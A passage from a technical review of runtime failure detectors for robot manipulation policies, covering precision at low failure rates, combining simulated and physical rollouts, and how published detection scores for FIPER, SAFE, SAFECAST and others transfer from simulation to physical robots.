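A laboratory that balances its test between failures and successes would find that nine alarms in ten are right. In a factory where the robot fails in 5% of attempts, two alarms in three would be false, and the operators might soon start to ignore them. The share of correct alarms, which is the monitor's precision, therefore has to be recalculated for the failure rate expected in use:

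precision = TPR × f / (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

Here f is the failure rate, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, so uncertainty in that rate makes precision very uncertain too. FIPER's result on the rope is equivalent to three false alarms in ten successes, which gives an interval of 7% to 65% for its false-positive rate. If the robot failed in 5% of attempts and FIPER caught every failure, anywhere from 7% to 44% of its alarms could be correct.

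A monitor that raises no false alarms in a small number of successful trials may still have a high false-positive rate. The 120-trial plan would include about 31 successes under normal conditions. If the monitor raised no false alarms in any of them, the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 9%. At a failure rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, as many as two-thirds of the alarms could still be false.

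For 90% of alarms to be correct under those conditions, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.5%. Demonstrating this would take about 570 normal successes with no false alarms, or around 40 hours of rollouts at four minutes each. Few laboratories will do that before deployment. A practical alternative is to run the monitor silently during the robot's ordinary work, where successes accumulate without extra trials, and turn on the response to alarms later.

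### Adding simulated rollouts to a physical estimate

A laboratory with 40 physical rollouts can run a thousand more in simulation overnight. It can then use the physical rollouts to correct for the simulator's errors, provided that each one has a simulated counterpart with the same starting condition. If it simply pooled the two sets, the simulator's errors would dominate the result.

Let the quantity of interest be the share of rollouts on which the monitor's verdict is right. For each of n pairs, Y is 1 if the verdict was right on the robot and 0 if it was wrong, and X is the same for the simulated counterpart. The laboratory also runs N extra simulated rollouts. The combined estimate is

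average Y in the pairs + (average X in the extra rollouts − average X in the pairs)

The two averages of X have the same expected value if the starting conditions of the pairs and of the extra rollouts come from the same distribution. Their difference is then zero on average, so the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased. The term in brackets compensates for luck in the choice of paired conditions. If the 40 paired conditions happened to be harder than usual, the simulator should do worse on them than on the extra ones, which raises the estimate.

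The variance shows when this is worth doing. Suppose Y and X both have variance v, and their correlation across pairs is r. The estimate is the average of Y − X over the pairs plus the average of X over the extra rollouts. The variance of Y − X is v + v − 2rv, so the whole estimate has variance

2v(1 − r)/n + v/N

For a rate of 80%, v is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. With 40 physical rollouts and no simulator, the standard error is √(0.16/40), or 0.063. Adding 1,000 extra simulated rollouts reduces it to 0.051 if the correlation is 0.7. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.076, which is worse than ignoring the simulator, because the simulator adds more variance than the correlation removes. The break-even correlation is ½ + n/(2N), which is 0.52 here.

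A weight w on the bracket avoids this loss:

average Y in the pairs + w × (average X in the extra rollouts − average X in the pairs)

This is still correct on average for any w fixed in advance, because the bracket is zero on average. Its variance is

v/n − 2wrv/n + w²v(1/n + 1/N)

which is lowest when w = r/(1 + n/N). With that weight, the variance is

(v/n) × (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

This is never larger than v/n, the variance without a simulator. If X and Y have different variances, w must also be multiplied by the standard deviation of Y divided by that of X.

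| Correlation | Standard error, physical only | Unweighted | Weighted | Physical rollouts with the same precision as the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.060 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 76 |

Suppose the monitor is right on 32 of the 40 physical rollouts and 34 of their simulated counterparts, and that it is right on both rollouts in 31 of the pairs. On the 1,000 extra simulated rollouts, it is right 88% of the time. The correlation between the physical and simulated results is about 0.67, and the best weight is about 0.72. Because the monitor's accuracy is three points lower on the paired simulated rollouts than on the extra ones, the estimate of its accuracy on the physical robot rises from 80% to about 82%. The standard error falls from 6.3 points to 4.8.

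Choosing the weight from the same 40 pairs makes the result look slightly more precise than it is. Forty pairs are also too few to estimate a correlation well, since an observed value of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.56. Setting the weight from pilot trials is better. A poor choice can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Even with a perfect simulator, chance limits the correlation between simulated and physical outcomes. If the robot drops the lid in half of its attempts from a given position, a simulated attempt from that position can't predict whether the robot will drop it in a particular physical attempt. When the randomness in the two settings is independent, the correlation between one physical and one simulated attempt can't exceed the intraclass correlation of repeated physical attempts. If that intraclass correlation is 0.1, a single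 simulated counterpart is nearly useless.

Simulated attempts are easy to repeat, though, so the laboratory can simulate each paired condition 50 times and use the average as X. This removes most of the simulator's own randomness and raises the limit to roughly the square root of the intraclass correlation, from 0.1 to about 0.3, or from 0.57 to about 0.75. The laboratory must then also run each extra simulated condition 50 times and average the results, and adjust the weight for the smaller variance of X.

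To calculate a true-positive rate, the laboratory can estimate two rates over all rollouts, the share that fail with an alarm and the share that fail, and divide the first by the second. If the combined estimates are 28% and 34%, the true-positive rate is about 82%. Using only the pairs in which both rollouts fail would bias the result, because it would discard physical failures whose simulated counterparts succeeded. To get an interval, the laboratory can repeat the whole calculation on random resamples of the pairs and of the extra rollouts.

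None of this works without matched conditions. RoboDojo, for instance, has no matched pairs, so its simulated and physical rates have to stay separate.

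## How well published detection results hold up on physical robots

When monitors move from simulation to a physical robot, some published scores fall to chance and others rise. In each study compared here, the tasks, the policy or the amount of data also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the physical robot.

### Large drops on new tasks

*SAFE* has the broadest comparison of detectors. It tests them on rollouts from a version of π0-FAST, both in simulation (LIBERO-10) and on a physical Franka arm. The physical rollouts cover 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The researchers trained each detector on most of the tasks, then tested it on new rollouts of those tasks (seen) and on three tasks left out of the training (unseen). They repeated this with different random divisions of the tasks, three times for simulation and five times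 for the arm. The table gives the average ROC-AUC.

| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Robot, seen | Robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 90% | 80% | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 93% | 84% | 77% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 92% | 84% | 80% | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 92% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94% | 84% | 76% | 54% |
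| LogpZO | 92% | 83% | 64% | 52% |
| Random network distillation | 89% | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| STAC-Single | 85% | 81% | 45% | 38% |

The three distance scores compare the policy's current features with stored features from earlier rollouts. Each takes the distance from past successes and subtracts the distance from past failures. LogpZO and random network distillation use neural networks to score novelty. LogpZO trains a network to turn random noise into familiar features, then runs it backwards on a new input and checks whether the resulting noise is unusual. Random network distillation is the two-network method that FIPER also uses. Both are normally trained on successes alone, but here the researchers trained a second copy of each on failures and used the difference between the two scores. STAC-Single compares one action plan with the next and needs no training.

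No detector exceeded an ROC-AUC of 64% on unseen physical tasks. The drop from simulation is much too large to be sampling error. Each division had 90 failures and 90 successes from these tasks, so the standard error near 64% is about 4 points if the rollouts are independent. The MLP's 4-point lead over nearest neighbours is less certain, because both scores varied by 5 or 6 points between divisions.

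On seen tasks, the MLP scored 87% on the robot and 90% in simulation. Real camera images and imprecise movements therefore don't prevent a detector from recognising failures, at least on tasks it was trained on. The first seven detectors in the table scored lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, by 7 to 10 points in simulation and 12 to 23 points on the robot. The seen scores are somewhat inflated both in simulation and on the robot, because the researchers used those rollouts to choose each detector's settings.

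These differences in ROC-AUC affect how many failures a detector catches. Suppose the scores of successful and failed rollouts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold allows false alarms in 10% of successes. A detector would then catch about 62% of failures if its ROC-AUC were 87%, about 46% if it were 80%, and about 22% if it were 64%.

STAC-Single did worse than chance on the robot, which means that successive plans tended to disagree more in successful rollouts than in failed ones. A likely reason is that the policy failed differently than on LIBERO, where π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements, which produce inconsistent plans. The physical failures included freezing, during which a policy can keep producing nearly the same plan.

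### Choosing a detector from simulated results

Even if every score drops on the robot, simulation could still help find the best detector. *SAFE* reports results in both settings for 13 detectors: the eight in the table, one based on clusters of features, and four based on the policy's confidence in its outputs. On unseen tasks, the rank correlation between the simulated and physical scores depends on which detectors the calculation includes.

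| Detectors compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The ten baselines other than STAC-Single | 0.66 |
| All eleven baselines | 0.55 |
| All eleven baselines and both SAFE detectors | 0.51 |

On seen tasks, the correlation for all 13 is 0.72.

Simulation results were more useful for ruling out bad detectors than for choosing the best one. Five of the 13 detectors scored below 70% on unseen simulated tasks, and none of those five exceeded 54% on the robot. The other eight scored between 80% and 85% in simulation. SAFE's MLP scored lowest of those eight in simulation but did best on the robot. STAC-Single and random network distillation, also among the eight, came last of all 13 on the robot and did no better than chance. The detector that did best in simulation, nearest neighbours with cosine distance, scored 5 points below SAFE's MLP on the robot.

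The eight scores from simulation were too close to rank. They differed by about 4 points, while each score's standard deviation across divisions of the tasks was 5 to 9 points.

### Changing the policy within the simulator

The same detectors can also fail in simulation. *SAFE* tested OpenVLA on the same LIBERO tasks as π0-FAST. On unseen tasks, LogpZO scored 53% with OpenVLA and 83% with π0-FAST, while random network distillation scored 47% and 82%. The OpenVLA scores are almost identical to the ones on the physical robot, 52% and 46%. Nearest neighbours with Euclidean distance scored 55% with OpenVLA, lower than its 60% on the robot. SAFE's MLP did better with OpenVLA, at 73%.

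For several detectors, switching to a different policy in the same simulator lowered scores as much as moving to a physical robot did. The low scores on physical robots could therefore reflect a large effect of the setting, but they could also occur without one.

Twelve detectors can be ranked on unseen tasks in all three settings, which are π0-FAST in simulation, OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on a physical robot.

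| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| π0-FAST in simulation and OpenVLA in simulation | 0.52 |
| π0-FAST in simulation and π0-FAST on the robot | 0.60 |
| OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on the robot | 0.90 |

Simulated rollouts of a different policy predicted the detectors' ranking on the physical robot better than simulated rollouts of the same policy family. With only twelve detectors, several of them closely related, the difference could be luck, but it fits with how the policies failed. In two-dimensional plots of the policies' features on LIBERO, π0-FAST's failures gathered in one region, even when they came from different tasks. OpenVLA often froze or shook in various positions, and its failures were spread over many small clusters. On the physical robot, the failures did not form a clear region.

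The plots are only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot may not show a separation that exists in the full feature set. For example, SAFE's MLP could separate successes from failures on physical robots for seen tasks, although the plot shows no clear boundary.

New tasks can also be hard for detectors in simulation. On SimplerEnv, nearest neighbours with Euclidean distance fell from 90% on seen tasks to 68% on unseen ones, a drop of 21 points compared with 20 on the robot. The drop was only 8 points for π0-FAST on LIBERO, so that setup may be an unusually easy test of whether a detector works on new tasks.

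### Higher scores on two physical tasks

FIPER had higher balanced accuracy on its two physical tasks than on any of its three simulated ones. The table gives the results from Römer and colleagues, who trained or calibrated a separate monitor for each task.

| Monitor | Sorting blocks, simulated | Stacking blocks, simulated | Pushing a T, simulated | Folding a rope, physical | Pushing a chair, physical |
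|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 66% | 73% | 71% | 85% | 96% |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 65% | 73% | 71% | 82% | 80% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 59% | 70% | 55% | 72% | 80% |
| LogpZO | 67% | 69% | 55% | 65% | 92% |
| STAC | 48% | 66% | 71% | 67% | 88% |
| Random network distillation on actions | 62% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 82% |
| Distance from feature clusters | 56% | 75% | 58% | 65% | 50% |

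All but the last monitor had a higher average on the physical tasks, so part of the explanation is probably the rollouts rather than FIPER's design.

FIPER scored 12 points higher on the rope task than on its best simulated task, but with only 20 rollouts per physical task, that gap amounts to two or three rollouts. The chair result is further from the simulated scores, but a few rollouts with different outcomes would still change it a lot.

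The order of the monitors also depends on the task. The rank correlation between simulation and the robot is 0.79 when scores are averaged within each setting, but the correlation between the two physical tasks is only about 0.2. LogpZO ranked second on the chair task but tied for fifth on the rope task. Because the rankings differ this much between physical tasks, a single simulated ranking is unlikely to match them all.

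The physical scores may be higher partly because both physical tests used only altered rollouts, while the simulated ones also included failures under normal conditions, which may be harder to detect. This can't be the whole explanation. In the simulated block-sorting task, FIPER missed about 35 of 140 failures. Only about 11 of the 140 happened under normal conditions, so it missed at least 24 under altered conditions. In the simulated T-pushing task, the main problem was false alarms, which occurred in about 58 of 103 successful rollouts. Only about 43 of the 103 were under altered conditions, so at least 14 of the false alarms happened under normal conditions.

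The chair failures may have been easier to recognise. They happened when the chair turned too far, for example because the robot didn't push the centre of the backrest. STAC, which treats disagreement between successive plans as a warning, caught all of these failures, but only 9% of those in simulated sorting and 35% in simulated stacking. In both simulated tasks, the robot could complete the work in several orders, so a change of plan was often harmless.

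### Detectors that lose to a constant alarm

A monitor can beat its competitors and still be of little use. Rajaprakash and colleagues compared SAFE with SAFECAST, a version that also learns from altered rollouts, and included an alarm that always sounds. The table gives the average F1 over nine permitted false-positive rates, from 10% to 90%. The failure rates are calculated from the F1 of the constant alarm.

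| Policy and setting | Failure rate | Constant alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 36% | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 71% | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| π0, robot | 58% | 73% | 41% | 54% |
| π0-FAST, robot | 62% | 77% | 75% | 81% |

In simulation, both detectors beat the constant alarm, though only narrowly with OpenVLA. On the robot, SAFE scored below the constant alarm with both policies, and SAFECAST beat it only with π0-FAST. With π0, none of the detectors reached the constant alarm's F1 at any permitted false-positive rate. The highest F1 was SAFECAST's 67%, at a permitted rate of 90%.

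When most rollouts fail, F1 favours frequent alarms, so a detector can score below a baseline that always raises an alarm and still have learned something. A better comparison is how many failures each detector catches at a tolerable false-positive rate.

The paper's F1 scores allow a rough estimate of the share of failures each monitor caught, which is its true-positive rate. Precision can't exceed 100%, so this rate must be at least F1/(2 − F1). At a permitted false-positive rate of 10%, SAFE's F1 with π0 was 81% in simulation, so it caught at least 68% of failures. On the robot, its F1 was 17%, so it caught only about 10% of failures if its alarms were at least as accurate as random ones. SAFECAST caught at least 81% in simulation and about 20% on the robot. With π0-FAST on the robot, SAFE caught at least 46% and SAFECAST at least 52%.

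Loosening the threshold also had opposite effects in simulation and on the robot. With π0 in simulation, SAFECAST's F1 fell from 94% to 66% as the permitted false-positive rate rose from 2% to 90%. A strict threshold already caught most failures, so loosening it mainly added false alarms. On the robot, F1 rose from 20% to 67%, because the strict threshold missed most failures. Choosing the threshold with the best simulated F1 would therefore have given almost the worst F1 on the robot.

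The figures that Rajaprakash and colleagues call ROC-AUC cover only part of the curve, so they can't be compared with full ROC-AUC figures. Their constant alarm, for example, gets 0%, where a full ROC-AUC would be 50%. SAFE's 55% with π0-FAST therefore doesn't show whether the detector did better or worse than in its original paper. The significance tests also need care. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for one 8-point gain on the robot, but the test compares 30 random seeds, not new rollouts.

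### Results from other laboratories

A detector's results are usually best in its original paper, because its designers know how to tune it and chose the tasks. Tests by other groups are therefore especially valuable, even when those groups are promoting a competing method.

Römer and colleagues tested STAC on two datasets from the 2024 paper that introduced it and on three new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 71% on the original simulated T dataset and 88% on the original physical chair dataset, but 48%, 66% and 67% on the new tasks. They attribute the lower accuracy to the number of ways the new tasks can be completed. If a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, its plans just before and just after it chooses a side can differ greatly, and STAC flags this change as a possible failure.

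STAC originally added up its score over the whole rollout, but this comparison used a window of the last 15 planning steps, so it isn't a strict repeat of the original method. In a separate comparison, adding up the score over the whole rollout could raise accuracy but delayed the alarms, partly because failed rollouts lasted longer.

LogpZO has an equally mixed record. It and random network distillation were the best detectors in tests by Xu and colleagues, who used single-task policies. On other groups' robots, LogpZO scored 92% on the chair, 65% on the rope and 52% on unseen tasks in *SAFE*. The first two figures are balanced accuracies and the third is an ROC-AUC, so the exact gaps mean little, but chance is 50% for both metrics. *SAFE* attributes the poor results to overfitting to the training tasks. It also modified LogpZO to use the policy's internal features and added a second network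 for failures.

The test by Rajaprakash and colleagues is the closest of these to an independent replication of SAFE on a robot. Like the original study, it used a Franka arm and a released π0-FAST policy with no further training. SAFE's average F1 was 75%, just below the constant alarm's 77%, which supports the original finding that the detector struggles under new physical conditions. But this result isn't strong evidence against the method, because the detector had only 47 rollouts to learn from, while the original study had 600 from its seen physical tasks to divide between training and validation.

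Other physical results also depend heavily on the task. STAC's scores with X-VLA varied widely across Seligmann and colleagues' six physical tasks. Schneider and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of about 73% over three physical tasks but 82% on pouring.

### Two papers, one set of chair recordings

FIPER's 96% on the chair task comes from the Sentinel recordings, so the 20 rope rollouts were the only new physical test data from Römer and colleagues.

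Reusing recordings makes comparisons between monitors fair and lets another group check the original calculations, but it can't show whether a result holds for a new chair, a new room or another day. If the original rollouts contained unusually obvious failures by chance, the detection results in both papers would be inflated.

Anyone combining published results should therefore count datasets rather than papers. Seven monitors tested on the same 20 chair rollouts provide seven comparisons but only 20 examples of the robot's behavior. The problem grows as more papers use the same recordings, because researchers can tune new monitors to failures they have already seen. A new monitor's result on the chair rollouts would be more convincing if its designers had fixed every setting before downloading the data.

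### What could explain the differences

Rollout length probably did not cause the drop in *SAFE*. *SAFE* cut the simulated rollouts short to remove the length cue but scored the physical ones in full. The detectors therefore did worse on the physical rollouts even though they had more of each one to work with, including late failures.

Rollout length could have helped monitors detect failures in the chair task, where the average rollout lasted 8 planning steps and the longest lasted 22. Several monitors added up scores over windows longer than 8 steps, which makes long, failing rollouts easier to flag. However, FIPER's first alarm in the failed rollouts came at about step 6 on average, so length alone probably doesn't explain most of its detections.

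The overall failure rate can't explain a change in ROC-AUC or balanced accuracy, but differences in failure rate between tasks can affect a score pooled across them. In SimplerEnv, the policy's success rate on the four Google Robot tasks ranged from 40% to 80%. A detector that scored every rollout by its task's failure rate would get an ROC-AUC of 69% on these tasks, without using any information about what the robot did. It would get 73% on the four WidowX arm tasks, and 50% on the physical Franka arm, where every task had 30 successes and 30 failures.

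This could make some simulated results look better than they are, especially on seen tasks. The alarm times on LIBERO are slight evidence of this. At a permitted false-positive rate of 15%, SAFE's MLP caught 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first timestep, before the robot could have done much wrong. The MLP may have been responding to a difficult task or starting position. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the MLP can detect an error during the task, such as a lid slipping.

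The gap in Rajaprakash and colleagues' results for π0 may be partly due to a lack of training data, since the simulated detector had about seven times as many training rollouts as the physical one. That doesn't explain the gap in *SAFE*, where the researchers had 600 rollouts from seen physical tasks and 350 from seen LIBERO tasks.

Severe changes to the scene may also explain the result for π0. The physical test included new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and robot starting positions. The simulated test used LIBERO-Plus, which also contains many changes, but nobody matched their severity to the physical ones. In the original SAFE study, the researchers did not deliberately disturb the scenes in either setting, so this explanation doesn't apply there.

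Differences in the policy are harder to rule out. The LIBERO version of π0-FAST had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the "unseen" simulated tasks were new only to the detector. On the robot, the researchers used a version trained on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from other robots, and collected no demonstrations of their own. Even the successful physical rollouts may have been somewhat unfamiliar to the policy, so a detector would find it harder to distinguish failures from unfamiliar situations. Testing this would require fine-tuning the policy on the 13 physical tasks and repeating the comparison.

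According to *SAFE*, the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. This is the best-supported explanation for that study's results. It fits the large drop from seen to unseen tasks, the scattered features and the poor results with OpenVLA in simulation. It also fits the results on the chair, where Römer and colleagues tested one task with one main type of failure. But the evidence comes from comparing studies and looking at plots after the results were known. A direct test would vary the number of failure types while keeping the robot and policy the same.

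### Which comparisons isolate the physical setting

None of the comparisons below isolates the effect of the physical setting, because none changes the setting while keeping the tasks, the policy and the detector the same.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE: π0-FAST on LIBERO and on the robot | Setting, tasks, policy training, types of failure, length of rollout scored | The total drop, but not its cause |
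| SAFE: seen and unseen tasks on the robot | Tasks, and whether the researchers used them to tune the detector | The cost of moving to a new task |
| SAFE: π0-FAST and OpenVLA on LIBERO | Policy and its failures | How much detection depends on the policy |
| FIPER: simulated and physical tasks | Setting, tasks, policies, share of altered rollouts, number of rollouts | That physical scores aren't always lower |
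| SAFECAST: π0 in simulation and on the robot | Setting, tasks, policy training, amount of detector training data | The total drop, but not its cause |
| SAFECAST: detectors trained in simulation and on the robot, tested on physical rollouts | Source and amount of training data, and the calibration rollouts | Whether training in simulation can be useful on a robot |
| Chair recordings in the Sentinel and FIPER papers | Monitors and analysis | Whether another group can obtain good detection from the same rollouts |

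SimplerEnv is the most practical starting point for a matched study, because its scenes copy real ones and its policies can learn from real images. *SAFE* includes eight SimplerEnv tasks but not their physical counterparts. A laboratory with one of the original robots could run the same trained policy on the same tasks in both settings, match the starting positions, and score every rollout with one detector, trained once and then kept fixed. Training a separate detector for each setting would bring back one of the differences the study is meant to remove. The laboratory should also record the types of failure. If the policy freezes on the robot but shakes in the simulator, detection could drop because the failures changed, even though the task and policy are the same.
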